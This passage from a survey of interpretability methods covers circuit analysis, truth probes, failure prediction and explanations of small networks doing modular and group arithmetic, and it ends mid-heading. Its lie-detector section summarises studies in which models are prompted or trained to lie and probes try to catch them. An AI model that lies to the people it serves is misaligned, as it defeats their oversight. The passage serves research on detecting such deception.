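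To find out what the model does on the new prompts, they repeated Wang and colleagues' search on them. The search found the same 26 heads, but the circuit needed 10 more connections to carry information from the second "Mary", and another 10 when Mary occurred three times. With these connections, the circuit did worse at the task but behaved more like the model. Its logit gap fell to 1.62 for two mentions of Mary and 0.97 for three, which is 77% and 79% of the model's.

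The model detects both repeats but usually suppresses John more, partly because two of the S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. The model also does better when Mary comes first, and one previous token head attends mostly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues leave the rest of the explanation to future work.

The list of heads still holds on the new prompts, but the list of connections is incomplete outside the original templates, and the algorithm does worst. When only one name repeats, "drop any name that repeats" gives the same answer as "suppress each repeated name to a degree that depends on order and other cues", so only the new prompts distinguish the two. Since the same heads matter in both cases, the algorithm was probably too crude from the start. Checking whether name order also affects the suppression in the original sentences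 would help confirm this.

If a model reuses the same heads on different inputs, that doesn't prove it is doing the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Franco and colleagues, who found that a single IOI head can carry different internal signals in different templates.

### Simplified models that match only on familiar data

Explanations usually simplify the model they describe. For example, a researcher may describe an attention head using only the few directions in which its queries and keys vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested such descriptions by building the simplified head into the network and comparing the result with the original network.

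In one study, researchers trained small transformers on sequences of 20 types of brackets, nested up to 10 deep, and tested whether the networks could predict the right closing bracket. They then simplified a network by reducing the second layer's queries and keys to four directions. The simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the familiar patterns rarely required.

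Friedman and colleagues found the opposite error in another simplification, which forced the head to put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original model on unfamiliar patterns but slightly outperformed it on deeper nesting, where the original got only about 75% right. An explanation can therefore match a model's behavior under one distribution shift but not another.

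The results were similar for larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The difference was especially large when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, lowered agreement on those names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear difference for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

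These networks are still small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time. They suggest that choosing the directions using some of the new data might reduce the problem. But a researcher who does that has fitted the explanation to the new data and needs another kind of input to test it.

### Truth probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers have trained probes to predict whether a statement is true, hoping to learn what a model "believes" and detect when it is lying. A probe that detects truth should still work on negated statements.

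In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B on statements about animals, cities and other topics, then tested them on scientific facts. Accuracy was 81–83% on ordinary statements such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 37–41% on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Guessing would have scored about 50%, and a probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, so these probes responded to it somewhat. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely accompanies truth in the training data.

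*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions this conclusion and proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. A weak model may not represent the truth of negated statements consistently, in which case no probe could read it. A tester should therefore check whether the model itself can judge the negated statements. The paper also counts any result better than chance as successful generalization, but a lie detector would need to be far more accurate than that.

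#### Searching for truth without labels

Another approach avoids labels, since researchers may not know what a model knows. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced, turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1, and to be confident. For each pair, it minimizes

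(*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no)))² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))².

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that properties other than truth also satisfy this formula. For any property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "q", a probe can output *p*(yes) = 1 and *p*(no) = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms are then exactly zero, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

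The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments. In one, they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about movie reviews. All the label-free methods they tested fell to chance accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Two simpler methods learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the contrast-consistent probes, depending on their random starting values. The activations still separated positive from negative reviews, though less prominently, so the model still represented sentiment.

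A more realistic version added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion. The prompt did say that everyone copies Alice's answers, so agreeing with Alice was a plausible continuation of the text. But this is also why the result is worrying. The methods could not separate what the model knows from what a character in the text thinks. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

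#### How later probes fare

Later probes do better on some shifts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes and a new one on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, every false answer followed a prompt that set up the character and every true answer followed "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe that detected only the prompt would have scored perfectly. They removed this clue by putting the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

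They also built tests that separate truth from things that usually accompany it. In one, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the false one, "[11]", follows it. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is roughly the chance that the probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false answer higher.

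| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

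Every earlier probe failed at least one of the tests. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the new probe's perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising, because its training data included questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. Its score of 0.98 with the same character prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. The researchers still expect other misleading cues to remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three of their tests for misleading cues but scored only 0.17 with the same character prompt.

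These results also depend on what counts as a lie. von Klinski and colleagues label an answer false if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails by this standard, but it might correctly detect whether the character is lying.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to lie and checked that their written reasoning showed they believed the opposite of what they said. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training.

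### Different circuits or different mechanisms

A circuit search often returns different connections for different inputs, which researchers may take to mean that the model uses different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this inference using five Pythia models. Each model was given a list of random words followed by the start of the same list, and had to copy the word that came next. For each model, the researchers ran the same automatic search three times on words from each of four frequency ranges and three times on a mixture of them, which produced 75 circuits in total.

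Circuits for the same frequency range shared slightly more connections than circuits for different ranges, which looks like specialization. To test for specialization, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions. They then added the connections found in only one condition, such as rare words, and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the condition the connections came from and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Across the five models, this share ranged from 81% to 97%. Swapping internal activations between frequency ranges also produced the expected answer at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model.

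As a control to show that this test can detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to recall an answer from a memorized table after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the networks used different groups of parts for the two rules. The transfer figure for those networks was −6%, meaning that the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

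Much of the variation between circuits came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three runs on the same frequency range. When several routes work equally well, small differences in the data can determine which ones the search keeps.

The evidence doesn't rule out a little specialization. Connections improved accuracy by 0.016 to 0.029 more on their own frequency range. The paper attributes this advantage to resampling ablation because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but the larger circuits had almost no accuracy left to compare under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, only 66% of the benefit transferred in the largest model, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The results cover only one family of models and two simple tasks, the second being subject-verb agreement.

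### A guarantee about the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the instability of circuit searches directly. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a part that appears in nearly all the runs, excludes one that appears in almost none, and abstains on the rest, which also stay out of the final circuit. They proved that the decisions to keep or exclude a part stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* examples, where

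*r* = log(1.5 − threshold) / log(deletion probability), rounded down.

For images, the usual settings are a threshold of 95% and a deletion probability of 60%. The formula then gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example, with 99.9% confidence. Covering 59 changes at the same threshold would require deleting about 99% of the examples in every run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

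This guarantee concerns which parts the method selects. It doesn't establish that the circuit matches the model or that it will work on a different kind of input. The proofs by Hadad and colleagues cover a different case, in which the circuit is fixed and its inputs vary within set limits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits from one kind of input work on another, but it offers no guarantee. Its results also suggest a risk in discarding unstable parts. If a model has two interchangeable routes and the search picks each about half the time, Anani and colleagues' method would abstain on both and leave a gap in the circuit.

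This doesn't seem to have done much harm in the experiments. On IOI, certified circuits got every answer right with 58% fewer connections than ordinary ones. They also did better than ordinary circuits on several unfamiliar sets of images, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The image results need careful interpretation for the same reason as S2 hacking. On one set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate, while the full model was 7% accurate. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Even a circuit that detects crocodiles well doesn't explain the model's behavior on photographs that the circuit classifies correctly and the model doesn't.

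### Reporting the domain

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify what they measured, which interventions they used, and which explanations the evidence can't distinguish. The domain needs a similar rule: list each kind of input on which someone compared the explanation with the full model, give the result for each, and claim nothing about other kinds. For the IOI circuit, the report could read:

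Under mean ablation, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's average logit gap on sentences from the 15 published templates, where only one name repeats. On sentences where both names repeat, the circuit's gap is 29% larger than the model's, so it does not explain the model's behavior there. The claim does not extend to other languages or to stories with three people.

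## Predicting the model's failures from the explanation

When both names repeat, GPT-2 small does much better than the IOI algorithm implies. A tester can look for such results deliberately by using the explanation to design an input on which the model should make a mistake, and writing down the expected mistake before running the model. This differs from checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's known errors.

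### Why a predicted mistake is strong evidence

A capable model rarely makes any particular mistake, so a mistake predicted from a wrong explanation probably won't happen. This makes the prediction a severe test of the explanation. A good ablation score is often weaker evidence, because rival explanations can also score well, as the naive IOI circuit did.

Suppose an explanation implies that the model will make the predicted mistake on 80% of the designed inputs, while a rival implies 10%. Each time the model makes the mistake, the odds in favor of the explanation over its rival increase by a factor of eight. Each time it doesn't, the odds fall to 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, of their previous value. An ablation score that both explanations imply leaves the odds unchanged.

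The test also runs the model without altering its activations, so a failed prediction can't be blamed on context distortion or on backup heads that take over after a knockout.

### Designing the test

Language models write numbers from left to right, but carries in addition move from right to left. To write the first digit of 147 + 255 = 402, a model needs to know whether the tens produce a carry, which here depends on the units. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, trained probes on three models at the point where each was about to write the first digit. In two of them, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the probes predicted the answer's second digit much better than its last, for which accuracy stayed below 24%. The researchers proposed that these models look only one digit ahead. If so, the models should have to guess the first digit of 147 + 255, because the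 tens add up to 9 and don't settle the carry.

The test has four steps:

1. Derive the input by finding a case where a step in the explanation goes wrong. Here these are sums whose tens add up to 9.
2. Predict the exact wrong output. For 147 + 255, the first digit should be 3 instead of 4 about half the time. A prediction of "some error" would also count a wrong last digit, which has nothing to do with this explanation.
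3. Run matched controls, which are similar inputs that the explanation says the model can handle. In 147 + 265, the tens produce a carry whatever the units are.
4. Report every attempt. If each input has a 5% chance of causing an error for any reason, a tester who tries 50 has a 92% chance of finding at least one "success".

Baeumel and colleagues ran 100 sums of each of five types. The table shows how often the first digit was right:

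| Type of sum | Example | Implied by the explanation | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | Right | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens only | 252 + 163 | Right | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

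The last type is the most informative. These sums were hard even though they involve no carrying, while 252 + 163, which does, was easy. Someone who thought only that models find carrying hard would have predicted the opposite.

The explanation correctly predicted which sums would cause errors but was wrong about how many errors there would be. The models did clearly better than guessing on the hard sums, so they probably have some information about the units. Baeumel and colleagues nevertheless describe the fit as precise, partly because they calculated that the explanation implies 97.4% overall accuracy on the first digit. Gemma scored 97.1%. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. With random digits, one pair in ten adds up to 9, so the explanation implies only about 95% accuracy.

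The third model, Llama-3-8B, got the first digit right at least 99% of the time on all five types. It writes three digits as a single token, so it can't be looking only one digit ahead. The researchers then gave it six-digit sums, which it answers in two tokens. Its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply when the carry started two digits beyond that token. This fits a revised explanation, in which the model looks one digit past the token it is writing.

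### Pasting objects into images

Earlier researchers tried similar tests on image classifiers. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) collected activations from a million images and arranged them on a map, with similar activations close together. For each region, they generated an image that would produce its average activation. When they compared the regions that support "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed that one detector seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball.

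This suggests that adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale should make the network answer "great white shark". A small baseball had this effect, but a larger one changed the answer to "baseball".

They then tested ten patches on 1,000 images each. The patches changed the model's answer to the predicted class in about two out of five images. The rate rose to about half when they used the most effective patch size and counted the best result from four corners, but that figure is less informative because each patch had several chances to succeed.

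Patches of random noise served as a control, in case the objects worked only by covering part of the original image. The control doesn't rule out that any ball would have had the same effect. A plain white ball would test whether the stitching matters.

Some predictions did worse. Noodles were less effective at turning a "frying pan" into a "wok", and Carter and colleagues pointed out that the noodles were closer to the middle of their map, where activations don't strongly favor either class. That explanation is reasonable, but it would have been better evidence if they had predicted the result before testing it. They also acknowledge that some comparisons yield no useful patches, that some pictures on the map have no effect when used as patches, and that they tested only one network. The figure of two in five therefore describes only these ten patches, not every prediction that could be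 derived from the map.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, predicted a network's behavior from descriptions of its individual neurons. They searched for logical formulas that describe when a neuron is active, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for a neuron in a scene-classification network. This neuron supports the answer "swimming hole", so making the water blue should weaken that answer. In one picture, the change made the network answer "grotto" instead. Another neuron supports "clean room" but also responds to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room".

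They did the same with a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One neuron responds to the word "nobody" and makes the output "contradiction" more likely. Given a sentence about three women preparing a meal, the network correctly labeled "The ladies are cooking" as following from it, but labeled "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" as a contradiction.

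Mu and Andreas selected these examples and give no overall success rate, but they did vary the size and position of three pasted objects. The igloo worked quite reliably. A cradle meant to make the model label a street "fire escape" was less reliable, and objects that were too small left the original answer unchanged.

The blue water also fooled other networks, whose neurons Mu and Andreas had not examined. They suggest that the networks all learned the same bias from their shared training data. The example is therefore weaker evidence about the particular neuron, because someone who had studied only the data might have predicted the same mistake. "Nobody" is weaker evidence for the same reason, since earlier researchers had identified it as one of the two words most strongly associated with contradictions in the dataset. The igloo did not fool the other networks, so it is better evidence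 in this respect.

### Characters that disturb a line count

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to count the characters in the current line. Some of the attention heads that do this counting attend back to the previous line break. The researchers also examined these heads in other kinds of text and found that, in listings of code changes, they sometimes attend to the marker "@@" instead.

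The researchers predicted that "@@" would disturb the count in ordinary prose too, even if the line stayed the same length. Inserting it made the heads attend partly to "@@" and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 79%. The effect also occurred when they asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two lines, regardless of the order of the options.

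As controls, they inserted 180 two-character strings at the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most probable next token. The researchers list only seven that disrupted the prediction substantially, including "@@", ">>" and "||". Someone choosing a string at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking one of the seven.

However, most of the seven are associated with code, so someone who only suspected that code symbols confuse the model would have had a much better chance. The stronger evidence is that strings that distracted the heads more also tended to disturb the line break more. But Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern on a single passage, after they had run the strings. A stricter test would be to measure how much new strings distract the heads, predict from this which ones will disturb the line break, and check the predictions on new passages.

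Other predictions from mechanisms are harder to assess because nobody measured how often they succeed. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains why some models go off track when asked to repeat a word many times, and uses the explanation to find inputs without repetition that cause the same abnormal activations. But the researchers did not measure how often these inputs make the model go off track, and some repeated words did not produce the abnormal activations.

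### Comparing with a tester who lacks the explanation

A rough association can predict failures without any account of the mechanism. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, 2025) predicted errors on figurative and other difficult language from how surprising the words in the input were, without using the model's answers or hidden activations. A fair test therefore compares a tester who has the explanation with one who does not, giving both the same model, data and number of attempts. If both correctly predict the same number of mistakes, the explanation did not improve the predictions.

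In one recent experiment, the explanation did worse than a simple baseline at predicting failures. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, reworded multiple-choice questions that the model Qwen3-32B had answered correctly. The model got 193 of the 2,394 reworded versions wrong. Their initial account treated each failure as a simple sum. It estimated how far the change that the rewording causes in a middle layer shifts the answers' scores, and predicted a failure if the shift was larger than the right answer's lead. This rule predicted almost no failures.

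The mechanistic account was also poor at ranking the rewordings by risk of failure. The chance that it ranked a failure above a non-failure was 0.683, where 0.5 is guessing. Ranking them only by how strongly the model had preferred the right answer on the original question worked better, scoring 0.869.

They later combined the lead with two measures of how far the activations diverge, and this score reached 0.953. Although its predictions were accurate, the score missed something that affects the model's answer. When they altered the *direction* of the change in the activations but kept the measures of its size the same, the answer could still change.

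Known mechanisms can also help predict errors without specially designed inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that combines the model's internal value for a key variable on a new input with activations from inputs the model is known to answer correctly. If the expected answer doesn't follow, the model has probably computed the variable wrongly. This requires activations from the new input, so it tests whether a mechanism is useful for flagging errors, not whether someone can predict them from the explanation alone.

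### Errors with other causes

Many unusual inputs cause errors for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a wrong output may depend on how the text is split into tokens, what the model computes, how the software picks the next token, or what the model has already written. Inserting "@@" changes the tokens as well as the heads' attention, so the error alone doesn't show which change caused it.

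A tester can check the supposed cause of a failure by repairing only the step that supposedly went wrong. In the line-length case, the tester would leave "@@" in the text but restore the heads' attention to the previous line break. If the model then predicts a line break again, the error probably came from those heads. The tester should make the same repair on the control strings, in case it encourages line breaks in general.

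Predicting failures from an explanation is much harder for long tasks. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, while the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings are largely unknown. An agent's mistakes can build up over many steps, so it may not be possible to predict a failure from any single input.

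### When the explanation predicts no failures

A correct explanation of a robust mechanism may not imply any mistakes. If a network adds three-digit numbers by tracking every carry, no three-digit sum should make it fail, so predicting no failures doesn't count against the explanation. But a vague explanation also predicts no failures, because it implies nothing about what the model will do on any particular input.

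A tester can distinguish the two by asking for risky predictions of success. If the network tracks every carry, it should get 246 + 155 right, whereas the one-digit explanation implies that it will guess. The tester can also predict the mistake that an intervention will cause. If one part of the network holds the carry from the tens, then replacing its activation in 147 + 265 with its activation from a sum without a carry should change the first digit from 4 to 3 and leave the other two unchanged.

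## Accepted explanations that later failed

Some explanations of how networks perform addition passed several tests but turned out to be wrong or incomplete, even though the networks were small enough to run on every possible input. Later evidence also challenged two influential claims about language models, one about how they learn from prompts and one about where they store facts.

### Modular addition

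Modular addition wraps around, so that 10 + 5 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They concluded that the network learned this algorithm:

1. Place each number *a* on a circle, at the angle *wa*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is called the frequency.
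2. Combine the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum. For example, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. Score each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, because only the right answer scores high on all five.

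The explanation did well in tests. Its formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits badly hurt the network's performance, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%.

#### A second algorithm

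In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, like the original network, and others had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. The researchers concluded that the networks with ordinary attention used the published algorithm, which they called the Clock, and that those with constant attention used a different one, the Pizza.

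On a 12-hour clock, the Clock algorithm adds the angles of 1 and 5 to reach 6. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between 1 and 5, which lies inside the circle, on the line through the center and 3. The halfway point for 2 + 4 is on the same line. So is the one for 8 + 10, which also equals 6 on a clock, but it is on the other side of the center. Each sum has its own line through the center, so the network can compute the answer from the line that contains the halfway point.

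This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A network using the Pizza algorithm should therefore be less certain when two numbers are nearly opposite, while under the Clock algorithm the distance between them should make no difference.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by restricting each network to one circle at a time. The accuracy of a network with constant attention fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles, its accuracy reached 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the distance.

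The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits. The Clock formula, using a single circle, still explained about 75%, which might have looked like a reasonable fit to someone with no other formula to try.

These results refuted the assumption that similar networks trained on the same task would learn the same algorithm, but not the explanation of the original network. Zhong and colleagues also mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose.

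#### One algorithm after all?

Other researchers then questioned whether these are two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argued that both kinds of network carry out the same abstract procedure. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion from the values that neurons receive.

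In the Clock algorithm, all pairs with the same sum map to the same point on a circle, so the pairs together form a ring. In the Pizza algorithm, the halfway points fill a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong's team had published, and found a disc in both. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice.

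If they are right, the original explanation was wrong about an inner step even for networks with ordinary attention. But the disc describes only the neurons' inputs, and Zhong and colleagues also found differences in the networks' outputs. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much of the computation the description has to cover.

The circles have held up better than the account of how the network combines them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and nobody has explained those networks in similar detail.

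### Three explanations of group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The six ways to shuffle three cards form another, because doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to find that single shuffle. Their main network handled five cards, which have 120 possible shuffles, but three cards are enough to explain the competing accounts.

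#### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers. Shuffles of three cards, for example, correspond to movements of an equilateral triangle with one card at each corner. Each shuffle leaves the triangle alone, turns it by a third or two thirds of a circle, or flips it over in one of three ways. A two-by-two matrix can describe each movement, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined movement.

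In this account, the network looks up the matrices for the two shuffles and multiplies them. To test each candidate answer, it multiplies that product by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If the candidate is right, undoing it returns the triangle to where it started, and the total is 2, the highest possible.

The five-card network provided plenty of evidence for this. The formula explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits using only two basic sets of matrices, one made up of 4 × 4 matrices and the other of single numbers that record whether a shuffle is even or odd. Replacing the neurons' activations with exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the part of the activations that encodes the 4 × 4 product raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for guessing. Networks trained on six other groups showed similar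 patterns.

#### Tracking one card at a time

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort shuffles into cosets, which are sets such as "every shuffle that moves the card in position 1 to position 3".

Suppose the network has to determine whether two shuffles together move a card from position 1 to position 3. The first shuffle moves that card to some position *i*, and the second moves the card in some position *j* to position 3. The original card ends up in position 3 only if *i* and *j* are the same. A neuron can check this by giving positions 1, 2 and 3 the values −2, 0 and 2, then subtracting the value for *j* from the value for *i*. The result is zero if the positions match.

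If the result isn't zero, either this neuron or a partner with the signs reversed activates. The network then lowers the score of every answer that moves the card from position 1 to position 3. With three starting positions and three end positions, there are nine such checks. The right answer never loses points, and every wrong answer fails at least two checks.

The logits can't easily distinguish this account from the matrix account. For three cards, the diagonal total is always one less than the number of cards that the candidate puts in the right place:

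| Candidate answer | Number of such candidates | Diagonal total | Cards in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two cards exchanged | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| All three cards misplaced | 2 | −1 | 0 |

A network that only counts correctly placed cards would therefore match the matrix formula perfectly without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this connection.

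"A Toy Model of Universality" proposed that small networks trained on group multiplication represent group elements as matrices and multiply them. "Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" later argued that most of the evidence for this explanation fits equally well with one in which neurons detect cosets, which are subsets formed by multiplying every element of a subgroup by a fixed element. It could not find the proposed matrix multiplication, except for the matrices that record whether a permutation is even or odd. The matrix explanation also does not account for how neurons affected the output. These effects had an average correlation of 81.4% between neurons for the same coset, but −0.2% between neurons for different, closely related cosets, even though those neurons often used the same set of matrices.

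The original researchers helped with this challenge to their work. Chughtai discussed the project with Stander and colleagues, and Nanda encouraged them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

#### Interventions that would have passed anyway

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account with interventions, and the results matched their predictions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, and the coset account can't be true of those networks. The table compares their accuracy with that of the five-card networks:

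| Intervention | Five-card shuffles | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the representations of the first and second inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one representation | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons output the size of a negative value instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that tends to raise the neurons' inputs | 88% | 49.80% |
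| Add noise that tends to lower them | 98% | 83.17% |

The pattern is the same in both columns. Letting neurons respond to negative values also lowered the loss in both, although Stander and colleagues had counted that improvement as evidence for cosets and against matrices. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that they didn't was weak evidence for it. Running the placebo control first would have shown this.

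#### Combining the two accounts

Wu and colleagues argued that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't fully explain how the neurons work together. The matrix account doesn't explain how neurons could multiply matrices when they can only add numbers and replace negative results with zero. The coset account doesn't specify which values the neurons should give to the positions. For example, the values 0, 0.001 and 5 would also cancel only when the positions match, but some wrong answers would lose almost no points.

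Their own explanation fills this gap. In the three-card example, the values are the positions of the triangle's corners measured along some direction, and all nine checks use the same direction. With the values −2, 0 and 2, the five wrong answers lose 4, 4, 8, 8 and 8 points whichever two shuffles the network receives, so the right answer wins by 4. Chughtai and colleagues found matrix entries in the weights because these values come from the matrices, and Stander and colleagues found cosets because the values stay the same within each coset.

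The new account also explained a puzzle from the first study. Networks for five cards learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another. Wu and colleagues point out that the more common set can use an arrangement of five points, which takes 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

This explanation is also incomplete. It fitted only about half of the 100 five-card networks that Wu and colleagues trained, and proofs of accuracy based on it succeeded for about the same share. In many of the others, the checks did not all use the same direction or some checks were missing. But all the networks they examined showed the basic patterns that both earlier teams had reported. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some theory behind one of those patterns, proving that training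 pushes each neuron in a two-layer network toward a single basic set of matrices.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Besides testing how induction heads work, as described earlier, researchers have disputed how much the heads matter. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they are responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. The idea spread widely, and the survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes induction heads as believed to be critical for this ability.

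Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during training at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improves. In small models without MLPs, ablations also provided causal evidence. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational, and they presented the general claim as a hypothesis.

#### Ablations that point to other heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs carry information about the task the prompt asks for. They ablated each kind in 12 language models and measured how well the models could still learn a task from a few examples. Performance depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models.

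Copying may not be enough to complete a prompt such as "hot → cold, tall → short, big →". An induction head would match the last arrow to the earlier ones and copy what followed them, giving "cold" or "short", both wrong. The right answer, "small", isn't in the prompt, so the model has to recognize that the task is to give opposites and then give the opposite of a new word.

#### Two definitions

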